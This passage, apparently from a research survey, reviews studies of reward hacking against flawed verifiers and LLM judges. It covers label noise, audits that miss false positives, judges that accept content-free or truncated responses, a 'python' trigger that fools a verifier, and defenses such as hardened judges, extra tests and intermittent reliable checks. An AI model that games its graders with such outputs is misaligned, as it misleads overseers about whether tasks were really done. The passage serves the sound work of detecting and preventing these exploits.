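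Real annotation errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 tasks that ask for a database query and corrected mistakes in 372 of them. Across five models, training on the uncorrected tasks led to accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, did not reliably help. On the mathematics problems, it failed even with the true error rates.

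### What a fixed audit can miss

An audit of answers from π_ref estimates the precision that sets the exact limit. This estimate is useful when training keeps π_ref's mix of accepted answers, as it roughly did in Zhang's experiment. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem and counted the false positives, which passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. These counts predicted which problems would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Because the samples were small, they missed some of these problems, including 74 that showed false positives only during training.

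An audit on ordinary answers is much less informative when the judge accepts content-free ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on 500 ordinary answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.88), but it accepted two thirds of the content-free responses. The starting policy hardly ever produces such responses, but during training it can come to produce little else. Even a correct count of errors can mislead. The one-sided arithmetic checker made fewer errors at the start than the symmetric one but did more harm.

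*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) looks for exploits in advance by combining how often the policy gives a suspicious output with how often the judge accepts it. It describes an output that makes up 4% of the policy's responses and passes 10% of the time, which yields about one rewarded response per training step. Over 300 steps, that gives about 300 rewards, roughly the level at which the policy had exploited a deliberately flawed judge. For another judge, the expected number of rewarded responses stayed below 0.17 per step, and the researchers did not train against that judge. The method covers only outputs that someone thought to test.

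### What hardening achieved

Zhao and colleagues made a judge harder to fool by fine-tuning it on 160,000 ordinary verdicts plus 20,000 responses cut off after their first sentence and labelled as wrong. Its average false positive rate on the content-free test responses fell to 0.1%, the worst case was 2.9%, and it agreed with human graders as well as before. The training data contained none of the test responses, so the judge had learned more than a list of phrases to reject. They did not use the judge to train a policy.

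Li and colleagues did test their hardened judge in training. According to the survey, fine-tuning the judge on known exploits reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets, including collapses onto empty outputs, which the fine-tuning had not covered. But a new search still found outputs that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, and a stronger policy or a longer run might find them too.

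Zhang calculated that fixing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the false positives. The full set of extra tests eliminated the 8.37 points of inflated training reward but improved the models very little. Gupta and Joshi report that closing loopholes in the graders for tool-using agents lowered the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' task success.

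If a fully reliable verifier exists but is too expensive to use on every step, a developer can use it on only some of them. Egashira and colleagues found that using it on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into delays. With "python", training still collapsed at that rate, and the reliable verifier had to be used on every second step to prevent this. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every response, so only the reliable one still influenced training.
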